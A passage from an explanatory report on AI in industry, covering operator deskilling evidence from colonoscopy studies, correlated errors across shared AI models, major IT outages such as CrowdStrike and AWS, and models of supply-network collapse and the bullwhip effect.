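The most widely discussed evidence on AI itself comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

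The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the effect is real, it occurred even though all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

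The study was observational, and Budzyń and colleagues list eleven limitations. The most important is probably that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, just after the centres introduced AI. The centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed, and the doctors may have been busier. The study had no comparison centre without AI. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which would also be expected if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

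The result is harder to interpret because, even with AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

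Two other studies found no loss. In one of them, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's change between the first and last stages was statistically significant. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

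*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single centre in Japan that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched patients.

The Norwegian and Polish results are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the figure was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The studies measured slightly different things, but a modest loss, around 0.8, would fit both. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. The effect might therefore fade once the AI is gone. That would be little help to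 a control-room operator, who has to take over at the moment the AI fails, after months of relying on it. The Japanese doctors were in that position too and did not get worse, although three years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

Critics also questioned what the Polish result means. Van de Sande and colleagues describe it as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors may search each image less closely because they are paying more attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. AI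 may therefore have weakened these doctors' unaided detection, but the evidence is too limited to treat this as an established effect, let alone to apply its size to a factory.

### From the clinic to the control room

The doctors' job most resembles that of a weld inspector whose software highlights suspicious welds. The medical results are a reasonable guide to that kind of work because the inspector, like the doctor, still does the whole task every day and sees plenty of cases.

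The colonoscopy studies are a poor guide to closed-loop control. A doctor using AI still steers the instrument and searches the screen, but an operator may not touch a well-automated process for months. The operator's skills therefore have more time to fade, so the reassuring results from Norway and Japan may not carry over. However, a plant often has protection that a doctor lacks, such as alarms and automatic shutdown. Loss of skill is also much harder to measure in a plant, because a serious emergency may happen once in a career, whereas adenomas turn up in about a quarter of colonoscopies.

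Experiments on process control have mostly studied how people retain a newly learned skill, rather than how experienced operators lose one. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, had 240 participants learn to run a simulated process and then compared practice, testing and mental rehearsal as ways of keeping the skill. Such experiments are useful for designing refresher courses, but forgetting a new skill may differ a lot from losing one that a person used for 20 years.

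Regulators and security agencies are already warning about this risk, despite limited data. CISA warns that operators may lose manual skills, and that they may miss safety information if the AI misses it first. The warning about skills is expert judgement without figures. It is plausible because Bainbridge's mechanism is convincing and the pilot studies partly support it, but nobody seems to have measured how much AI reduces the skill of experienced plant operators.

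### Norsk Hydro's return to manual operation

A cyberattack on Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, tested whether a modern manufacturer can run without its computers. On 19 March 2019, criminals encrypted files across its network and demanded a ransom. Hydro refused to pay, cut its plants off from the network and told them to keep running by hand where they could.

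The company's smelters kept producing at close to normal rates with more manual work, but the division that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames fell to about half its normal output in the first days. A week after the attack, most of that division was back to 70–80% of normal output, but its building-products unit was still almost at a standstill. The company estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, roughly 35 to 40 million US dollars.

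Several things made manual operation possible. The attack had mainly hit office computers and the systems that pass orders and production data to the plants, so much of the equipment that directly controlled the machines still worked. Some plants had orders and settings on paper, and enough people remembered how to work manually. The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help former colleagues run production lines as they had in the past.

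In "manual" operation, staff mostly read orders from paper and entered the settings themselves. They did not usually balance an unstable process by turning valves. Hydro therefore showed that a manufacturer can survive for weeks without its business networks, at considerable cost, but its experience is much weaker evidence that operators could replace a learned controller that has failed.

A more automated plant could probably do the same if its AI only adjusts targets for conventional controllers. Staff could print a set of safe targets every week, and the controllers would hold them, though this would waste some energy. The distillation process at the Japanese chemical plant would be harder to run without its AI because it has no good conventional controller as a backup. When the learning system took over in 2022, the plant had people who had worked the valves by hand the day before. If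 the system fails in 2035 and those people have left, the plant may have to shut the process down until the system works again.

Companies also cannot rely on retired workers indefinitely. Bainbridge feared in 1983 that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Hydro could still call on such people 36 years later, which suggests that these skills can disappear slowly. Training newcomers who have never worked manually is a separate problem.

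### When automation is safer anyway

Automation may make a plant safer even if its operators lose skill, because it can also prevent the emergencies in which they would need that skill. The expected number of accidents is roughly the number of emergencies multiplied by the chance that operators fail to handle one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has ten emergencies in a decade and its operators fail in 2% of them, which gives 0.2 accidents. If automation prevents nine of the ten, the operators would have to fail more than 20% of the time before the plant became less safe than it was. Deskilling therefore has to be severe to cancel out a large gain in reliability. However, this calculation overstates the benefit of automation, because machines tend to deal with the easy emergencies and the one that remains is likely to be harder than the nine they prevented.

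Colonoscopy offers real figures for the same trade-off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points when AI is on and lose 6 when it is off, patients benefit overall as long as it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. They suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in them may already have lost some unaided skill. If the whole 8.1 points is relative to that lower level, the threshold rises to about 74%, which a reliable system would still easily exceed. AI also seems to help doctors in ordinary practice. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's level of skill. But an industrial plant cannot rely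 on averages in this way, because one bad hour without AI could destroy equipment or kill someone.

Some automation avoids the problem by reversing the usual division of labour. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the driver stays in practice by doing the routine driving, and the machine acts in the emergency. Cicchino (2017), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as similar cars without them. Bainbridge also recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to react. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

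### Keeping operators in practice

Slower failures leave people time to act, provided they have practised. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. van de Sande and colleagues propose much the same for doctors, calling it "AI-off practice", and add that hospitals should track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Many factories could do this tracking cheaply. For example, an inspection line could hide the software's markings on one weld in every 50 and record what the inspector finds. Neither proposal comes with a measured effect, though Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about recent practice suggests that manual running would help. Each time a plant runs manually, it gives up some of the AI's savings.

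Operators can practise on simulators where running a plant manually is too risky. In *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality, and afterwards they made fewer errors and responded faster. In a second study, 45 participants practised teamwork in three short game-like sessions at work, also with promising results. The groups were small, and trainees differ from experienced operators whose skills have faded, so the size of the benefit for those operators remains uncertain. Vogel and colleagues note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. The pilots in the flying studies therefore probably had more regular practice than many plant operators get, yet some of their skills had still declined.

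A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, however realistic it is. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. In her view, it is inadequate to train people to follow written procedures and then expect them to use their own judgement when the procedures don't cover a situation.

Design can also keep operators thinking about the process while the AI runs it. CISA suggests training them to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own eyes and ears. TAIMI's *Steps Towards Meta-Theoretical Foundations for Resilient Human-AI Transformation in Industrial Systems*, from a Finnish research project, uses the example of glass tempering to argue for AI that is explainable enough for operators to diagnose the fault when it fails. It does not measure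 the effect on operators' skill.

Such designs can also reduce performance. Bainbridge pointed out that for operators to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when a faster method exists. Bainbridge also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

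Operators need more training as automation improves. If a plant's controls fail every week, its operators get plenty of practice in their normal work, but if the controls fail once in five years, the company has to provide that practice through simulator time or manual running. Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training.

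## How firms that share AI systems could fail together

When operators lose the skill to run a plant without AI, the problem is mostly confined to that plant. If a supplier's AI fails and its operators cannot take over, that supplier stops, but its customers may get by for a while on stocks or by buying elsewhere. They cannot do so if the other suppliers' AI fails on the same day for the same reason.

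Suppose 100 suppliers each run their own scheduling software, and each system fails independently on 1% of days. On an average day one supplier is down, and ten or more are down together less than once in a million days. If all 100 instead share one system that also fails on 1% of days, the average is still one supplier a day, but all 100 stop together about once every 100 days. If the shared system fails half as often as the old ones did, a manager who looks only at their own firm's downtime would see an improvement, but all 100 suppliers would still stop together about once every 200 days.

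Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, much as farmers in a region may all plant one crop. Firms can also share a data centre, or a software company that updates all their machines. They can be disrupted together even when nothing has broken. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which deals with insurance for AI agents, gives the example of a supplier withdrawing a widely used model, so that many businesses have to adapt at the same time.

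### Two backups with one weakness

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables several units that were supposed to fail independently. Suppose a plant has two control units, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each unit's failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty update that both units receive. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each unit fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009. The chance of losing both is then approximately:

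0.009² + 0.001 = 0.000081 + 0.001 ≈ 0.00108

This is eleven times higher than before, although each unit is individually just as reliable. A third identical unit would lower the figure only to about 0.00100, because the shared fault would disable that one too. The plant would do better to spend the money on removing the shared cause.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two decision-makers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

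P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. In the example of the two control units, ρ is only about 0.1, which most people would call weak, but it multiplies the risk by eleven. Gorbett and colleagues also consider two decision-makers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong at once 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. Their individual accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

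*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that people also make the same mistakes as one another, because of shared culture, common biases and overlapping information. Buyers at ten car-parts firms who all read the same forecast of weak demand may all order too few chips. Replacing them with AI makes simultaneous failure more likely only if the models are more alike than the buyers were.

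### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. Across 71 models on one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

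Some of this agreement comes from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributed such agreement to flaws in the test. As models improve, faulty questions probably account for a larger share of the answers still marked wrong, which could partly explain why the best models look so similar.

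Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A company that has nine models check a production plan might therefore be getting the equivalent of only about two independent opinions.

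Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This is close to the comparison that matters for industry, but it favours people because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A mistake that most of them shared would therefore have counted as correct.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems. A statistical model that allowed for the correlation between each pair predicted only 2.3%. The result rests on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen asked the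 same questions without answer options, the models tested all failed on 12.7%. With dozens of models choosing among a few options, one of them will often be right by luck, but a production planner rarely has a list of options that is sure to include the right one.

Buying from different companies seems to reduce shared errors less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models' internal signals it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the study's formula, joint error also depends on how accurate each model is, so a firm that switches to a less accurate model for variety can lose the benefit of less correlated errors.

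Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such studies detect monoculture at all, because even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same questions if those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that all the models got wrong because of a shared weakness would also be counted as hard. They conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

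The reason the models failed together affects the remedy, though it makes no immediate difference to a factory that has stopped. If they all failed because the problem was hard, independent human planners might well have failed too, and a different model would not help. But if they failed because they learned from the same data, a planner with other information might have noticed the mistake.

None of these studies tested industrial decisions. Two predictive models trained on pump vibrations at different plants probably have less in common than two chatbots do, so the results apply more directly to purchasing and planning agents built on general language models. Small models may share weaknesses too, because developers often train them on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that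 defects that attackers can exploit may pass from the large model to every small one trained this way. Two controllers from competing brands could then have the same hidden weakness if their models were distilled from the same large one.

### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model works correctly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm and both end up worse off than if neither had.

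Their example is hiring, but the reasoning also fits two carmakers looking for a battery supplier when each supplier can take only one more customer. The carmakers choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked supplier that is still free. A carmaker can use a ranking by its own experts, which is independent of its rival's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for everyone who uses it. If both use the algorithm and it underrates an excellent supplier, both are likely to miss it. If the second carmaker asked its own experts instead, they might still spot that supplier.

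The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top choice in either one is better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that chooses second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since a good option is then more likely to be left.

If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use whatever its rival does. Yet the two firms would do better overall if both relied on their experts.

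An example with two carmakers and three suppliers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either carmaker, shows the size of the effect. Suppose rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. The experts rank the best supplier first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, so both carmakers prefer the algorithm. When both use it, the best supplier gets no contract 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both use their experts, and the combined value of the two contracts is about 0.2% lower.

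Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples include losses of about 4% with two firms and roughly 0.2% with three. They can also construct cases in which sharing turns an overall gain into a loss. The outcome depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but under the Plackett–Luce model, which is also common, sharing does no harm. If the algorithm is much better than the experts, the firms gain by sharing it.

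Raghavan's later paper with Hedden presents the danger as less serious. It extends a result showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Losing half the value would matter, but that is the worst case. The theorem matters even less for industry when one supplier can serve everybody, since two carmakers can both buy steel from the best steelworks. It is most relevant when capacity is scarce, for example during a chip shortage. This possible loss of welfare is a much weaker argument against shared AI in industry than the risk that all firms stop at once.

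### Outages that reached many firms

Conventional software already poses this risk. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers running its protection software. These were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many were in hospitals, banks and airports. The update made the software read a data field that did not exist, and CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the error. AI did not cause the failure. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Amazon's AWS outage exposes automotive production's digital vulnerability*, the crash cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, and Mercedes-Benz had to halt production across its sites.

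A fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, caused the next disruption on that scale. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes interfered with each other and left the address record of an important database service empty, so other programs could no longer find their data. *The sneeze that gave half the internet flu* (Cabral, 2025) reports that the problems lasted about 15 hours and affected 142 AWS services. AI did not cause this outage either, but SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Perplexity among the services that users could not reach. A planner whose company software was down might therefore have been unable to get help from a chatbot.

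Manufacturers seem to have suffered fairly little disruption from the outage. Volkswagen's production platform runs on AWS, connects 43 plants and hosts more than 1,200 AI applications, including visual quality checks. Yet Automotive Manufacturing Solutions found no immediate reports of widespread stoppages at car plants. It attributes this to computers inside the plants, which handle many of the time-critical tasks, and to the outage beginning at night in North America. The timing is a weak explanation, because the outage lasted 15 hours, long enough to cover most of the next working day. The magazine also suggests, without direct evidence, that some plants may have kept running with poorer quality data and dealt with the problems privately.

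Local computers protected plants from the AWS outage, because the fault was in a distant data centre, but not from CrowdStrike's update, which crashed the local computers themselves. A manufacturer that moves its AI from the cloud into the plant therefore stops depending on a shared data centre, but it may still be exposed to the same faulty update as other firms if one company updates every copy.

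AI may have played a part in only one of these cases, Amazon's failures of March 2026. The company's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, and during one of them customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. That reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for.

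Amazon publicly denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. It also said that AWS was not involved and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

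By Amazon's own account, bad advice from an AI tool contributed to one incident, though the company describes the cause as "unrelated to AI". The causes of the other incidents remain disputed. According to an internal note quoted by CNBC, safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, but this doesn't show that AI caused any particular crash. The incident Amazon acknowledges looks like automation bias in an office, and it had wide effects because so many people depended on the software the engineer was working on.

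### What firms gain by sharing

A shared system has the advantage that one repair can reach every firm that uses it. If a scheduling model mishandles public holidays, its supplier can correct it once for 100 plants, whereas 100 separate models might each need investigating. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to detect when one algorithm's ranking determines the results.

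The CrowdStrike case shows the limits of this benefit. The company withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not receive the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A supplier can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few customers first, say 1% of plants, and waiting for faults to appear before sending it to the rest. However, this does not help with a fault that was in the model from the start and appears only in unusual conditions, such as a sudden shortage that every plant faces in the same week.

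Large AI providers may also be more reliable than small ones, since they can afford specialists and round-the-clock monitoring. Suppose each of the 100 suppliers has its own system that is down on 1% of days, and they all switch to a shared one that is down on only 0.1%. Average downtime falls by 90%, but about once every three years all 100 suppliers stop on the same day.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the damage grows with the number of plants stopped at once. If 100 stopped plants do exactly 100 times as much damage as one, the shared system does a tenth as much damage on average as separate systems. But the damage may grow faster, because customers run out of alternatives as more suppliers stop. If it grows with the square of the number of stopped plants, the shared system does about five times as much damage on average as separate ones. Each supplier would still choose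 the shared system, because each sees only its own downtime.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared system can keep the benefits of variety by combining several algorithms. In their simulations of hiring, one shared system that averaged many independent estimates chose slightly better candidates than firms using those estimates separately, and both did better than a shared system with a single estimate. This benefit depends on the estimates being independent, and Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes. Combining algorithms also addresses only errors of judgement. An outage in the data centre that runs the combined system would disable all its algorithms together.

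Firms can also keep a different kind of backup, even one that is less reliable than the main system. Suppose the main AI scheduler fails 1% of the time. If the backup is a second AI scheduler that also fails 1% of the time but shares half of its failures with the first, the plant has no schedule about 0.5% of the time. If the backup is a crude fixed timetable that fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, the plant has no schedule only 0.1% of the time, a fifth as often. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* likewise recommends checking AI with different methods, such as human review or fixed rules, as well as with models that have a different training history.

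Such a backup costs money even in years when nobody needs it, and staff have to stay in practice with it. It can also depend on the main system in ways nobody has noticed. AWS divides its data centres into separate regions so that customers can switch to another if one fails. In October 2025, some firms that had paid to spread their systems over several regions still lost service, because certain worldwide AWS functions relied on the region in Virginia where the fault began. A plant can look for such hidden links by switching off the main system on a quiet day and seeing whether the backup still runs.

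## How stoppages and order swings spread through supply networks

A failure at one firm can disrupt others that share no software with it, because a factory cannot run without parts even if its own systems work. Disruption spreads from supplier to customer when deliveries fail, and from customer to supplier when orders suddenly rise or fall. AI could affect both, since it can decide how much stock to hold and which suppliers to use, and can place the orders.

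### A network with a cliff edge

In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants led 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to shut down, which cost the company $2.83 billion in earnings. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) cites such cases to motivate a mathematical model of how failures spread. In the model, each firm needs several customised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. It can produce only if at least one supplier of each input is itself working and manages to deliver.

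Suppose every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. Let x be the probability that any one supply link works, so that no strike, late ship or misread specification gets in the way, and let r be the share of firms able to produce. A given supplier comes through with probability xr, because both the supplier and the link have to be working. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)², so the firm obtains that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)². It needs both inputs, which means squaring this again. In a very deep network a firm is in the same position as its own suppliers, so r has to satisfy:

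r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

If each link works 90% of the time, about 97% of firms produce. As links become less reliable, that share falls gradually at first, reaching 79% when x, the probability that a link works, is 27/32 (about 0.844). Just below that value, the equation's only solution is zero, and production collapses.

| Probability that a link works | Firms producing in a very deep network | Firms producing after five tiers |
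|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.84 | 0% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 74% |

The last column shows how the collapse builds up. At x = 0.80, 92% of the firms in the first tier that needs customised parts can produce. In the next tier only 87% can, because some of their suppliers have already stopped producing. The share falls to 74% by the fifth tier and to under 8% by the thirteenth. Below the threshold, the share keeps falling from tier to tier. Above it, each drop is smaller than the last and the share levels off.

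The cliff appears only when firms need more than one customised input. With a single input and two suppliers, the share of working firms falls steeply but without a jump, and reaches zero at x = 0.5. The cliff also disappears if a firm can turn to any working supplier, not just the ones it has arrangements with. In that case, about 95% of firms would produce at x = 0.84.

### Why firms would stop at the edge

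A planner in charge of the whole network would never leave it at the threshold of collapse, since spending a little more on reliability would make it much safer. In Elliott and colleagues' model, each firm decides for itself how much to spend on its links, for example by visiting suppliers or checking odd instructions. Over a range of profitability, the firms' choices leave the network right at the threshold. The proof covers products with three or more inputs, and numerical exercises suggest the result also holds for two.

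A firm that strengthens a supply link pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. If the maker of window motors becomes more reliable, the door supplier and the carmaker also become more reliable without paying for the improvement. Competition adds to the problem because new firms enter while the network is reliable and profitable, which lowers profits and gives every firm less reason to spend on reliability. Elliott and colleagues argue that the edge of collapse is a natural place for this process to stop. A modest subsidy for stronger links would raise output but could still leave the network at that edge.

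A network in this position looks healthy because it copes with a fire at one plant or a strike at another. Such accidents average out over many firms. The network collapses when something weakens every link slightly at the same time, such as tighter credit or an epidemic. Surviving local accidents therefore gives managers little reason to think their network would survive a shock of this kind.

### What AI purchasing could do to the threshold

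The model contains no AI, but purchasing software can change the quantities in it, such as the number of suppliers per firm. Suppose each firm has three suppliers for each of its two inputs and links work 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, about 98% of firms can produce. If one firm drops its third supplier for each input, its own chance of producing falls to about 91%, which may be acceptable if spare suppliers are expensive. If all firms do the same, the threshold for link reliability rises from about 65% to 84.4%. Links that work 80% of the time then fall below the threshold, and a deep network stops producing altogether.

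Trimming stock has a similar effect. A door supplier with a week's worth of motors can keep working when a delivery is three days late, but one with a few hours' worth has to stop, so the same delay now counts as a failed link. Managers cut stocks and suppliers to save money long before AI. But software that reviews every part every day could find many more such savings. If its only target is cost, it would make these cuts at thousands of firms, and none of them would see the effect on the threshold.

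AI could equally well move a network away from the cliff. An agent that finds a working supplier within hours brings the firm closer to the version of the model with no cliff. This would help most with standard parts. Customised parts need tooling, testing and, in the car industry, often the carmaker's approval, and a faster search does little to shorten those steps. Managers could also tell the software to put a price on the risk of a stoppage, but each firm would still have reason to count only its own losses.

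### How far to trust the model

The model is highly simplified. It assumes that a firm either produces or doesn't, that all firms are alike, and that links fail independently, and it doesn't explicitly include inventories. Elliott and colleagues show that production can still collapse suddenly when products differ in how many inputs and suppliers they have, and argue that the same is true when losses are partial. When products differ, a single product close to collapse endangers everything that depends on it, however reliable the other products are.

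The assumption that supply chains are very deep matters more. With five tiers of customised parts, a fall in x from 0.90 to 0.80 cuts the share of working firms from 97% to 74%, which is a severe loss but a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse. The assumption that links fail independently understates fragility, because a fault in shared software could break many of them on the same day.

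The model also gives no value of x for any real industry. It proves that a healthy-looking network can be close to collapse and explains why firms might bring it there, but it does not show that car making is close now. A collapse also need not last, because firms could rebuild their links, though evidence that Elliott and colleagues cite from real disruptions suggests that this takes several quarters.

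### Five weeks without Jaguar Land Rover

A 2025 shutdown at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) showed how far one stoppage can spread, although the cause was a cyberattack rather than AI. JLR halted production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that rates such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected around 5,000 businesses. The Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a hacking collective, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

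The halt is documented, but the cost and the number of businesses affected are estimates from the Centre's model. The security news site teiss gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and adds that the loss could be higher if the attack had seriously affected operational technology. The central estimate therefore doesn't depend on serious damage to the machines. Losing the business systems around them can be enough to stop a carmaker, although Norsk Hydro kept its smelters running by hand in 2019.

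JLR bore more than half of the cost. The rest averaged less than £190,000 each across 5,000 businesses, but individual losses would have varied widely. A small firm that makes parts only for JLR would have lost nearly all its sales for five weeks, while a large one with other customers might have been barely affected.

Most of this damage spread from customer to supplier, the reverse of the direction in the model. Suppliers could still make parts, but their customer had stopped taking them. Having a second customer protects a supplier against this in a way that a second source of motors does not. The damage can also spread back to customers, because a supplier that goes bankrupt during the halt cannot deliver to anyone afterwards.

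A faulty AI planner that stopped the plants would have caused much the same losses as the criminals did. The case shows roughly how much damage a failure of a large manufacturer's systems can do, but not whether AI makes such failures more or less likely.

### How small changes in demand become large ones

Swings in orders can disrupt a supply network even when every delivery arrives. The bullwhip effect is the growth of these swings as orders pass from customers up to distant suppliers. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), by Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner, Jennifer Ryan and David Simchi-Levi, showed that it can happen without panic or mistakes.

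Take a firm that forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. It keeps enough goods in stock and on order to cover demand over the lead time of L periods, which is how long a delivery takes. Planners call this an order-up-to rule. Each period the firm reorders what it has just sold, plus or minus any change in its target. When a new period enters the average and the oldest one drops out, the forecast moves by 1/p of the difference between them, so the target moves by L/p of it. The order is therefore:

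order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × oldest demand

If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a lower bound, since a firm that also keeps adjusting its safety stock will add to the swings. With a lead time of two weeks and ten weeks of demand history, the ratio is 1.48. For four such firms in a row, the ratio compounds to 1.48⁴, or about 4.8. If all four could see what customers actually buy, the formula would use their combined lead time, L = 8, and the ratio would be 3.88. Sharing demand data therefore removes only about a quarter of the extra variance in this example.

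The formula suggests that AI could make orders either more or less variable. If software reacts to the last five weeks instead of ten, the ratio rises to 2.12 per firm and about 20 over four firms. If agents instead process orders faster and cut the lead time from two weeks to one, the ratio falls to 1.22 per firm and about 2.2 over four.

People's ordering decisions add further swings. In a well-known 1989 experiment, John Sterman of MIT found that players did not fully account for goods they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered them again. Automated traders that react to one another have caused flash crashes in financial markets within minutes. Goods move much more slowly, so a planner has longer to intervene if somebody is watching the orders.

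### AI agents in the beer game

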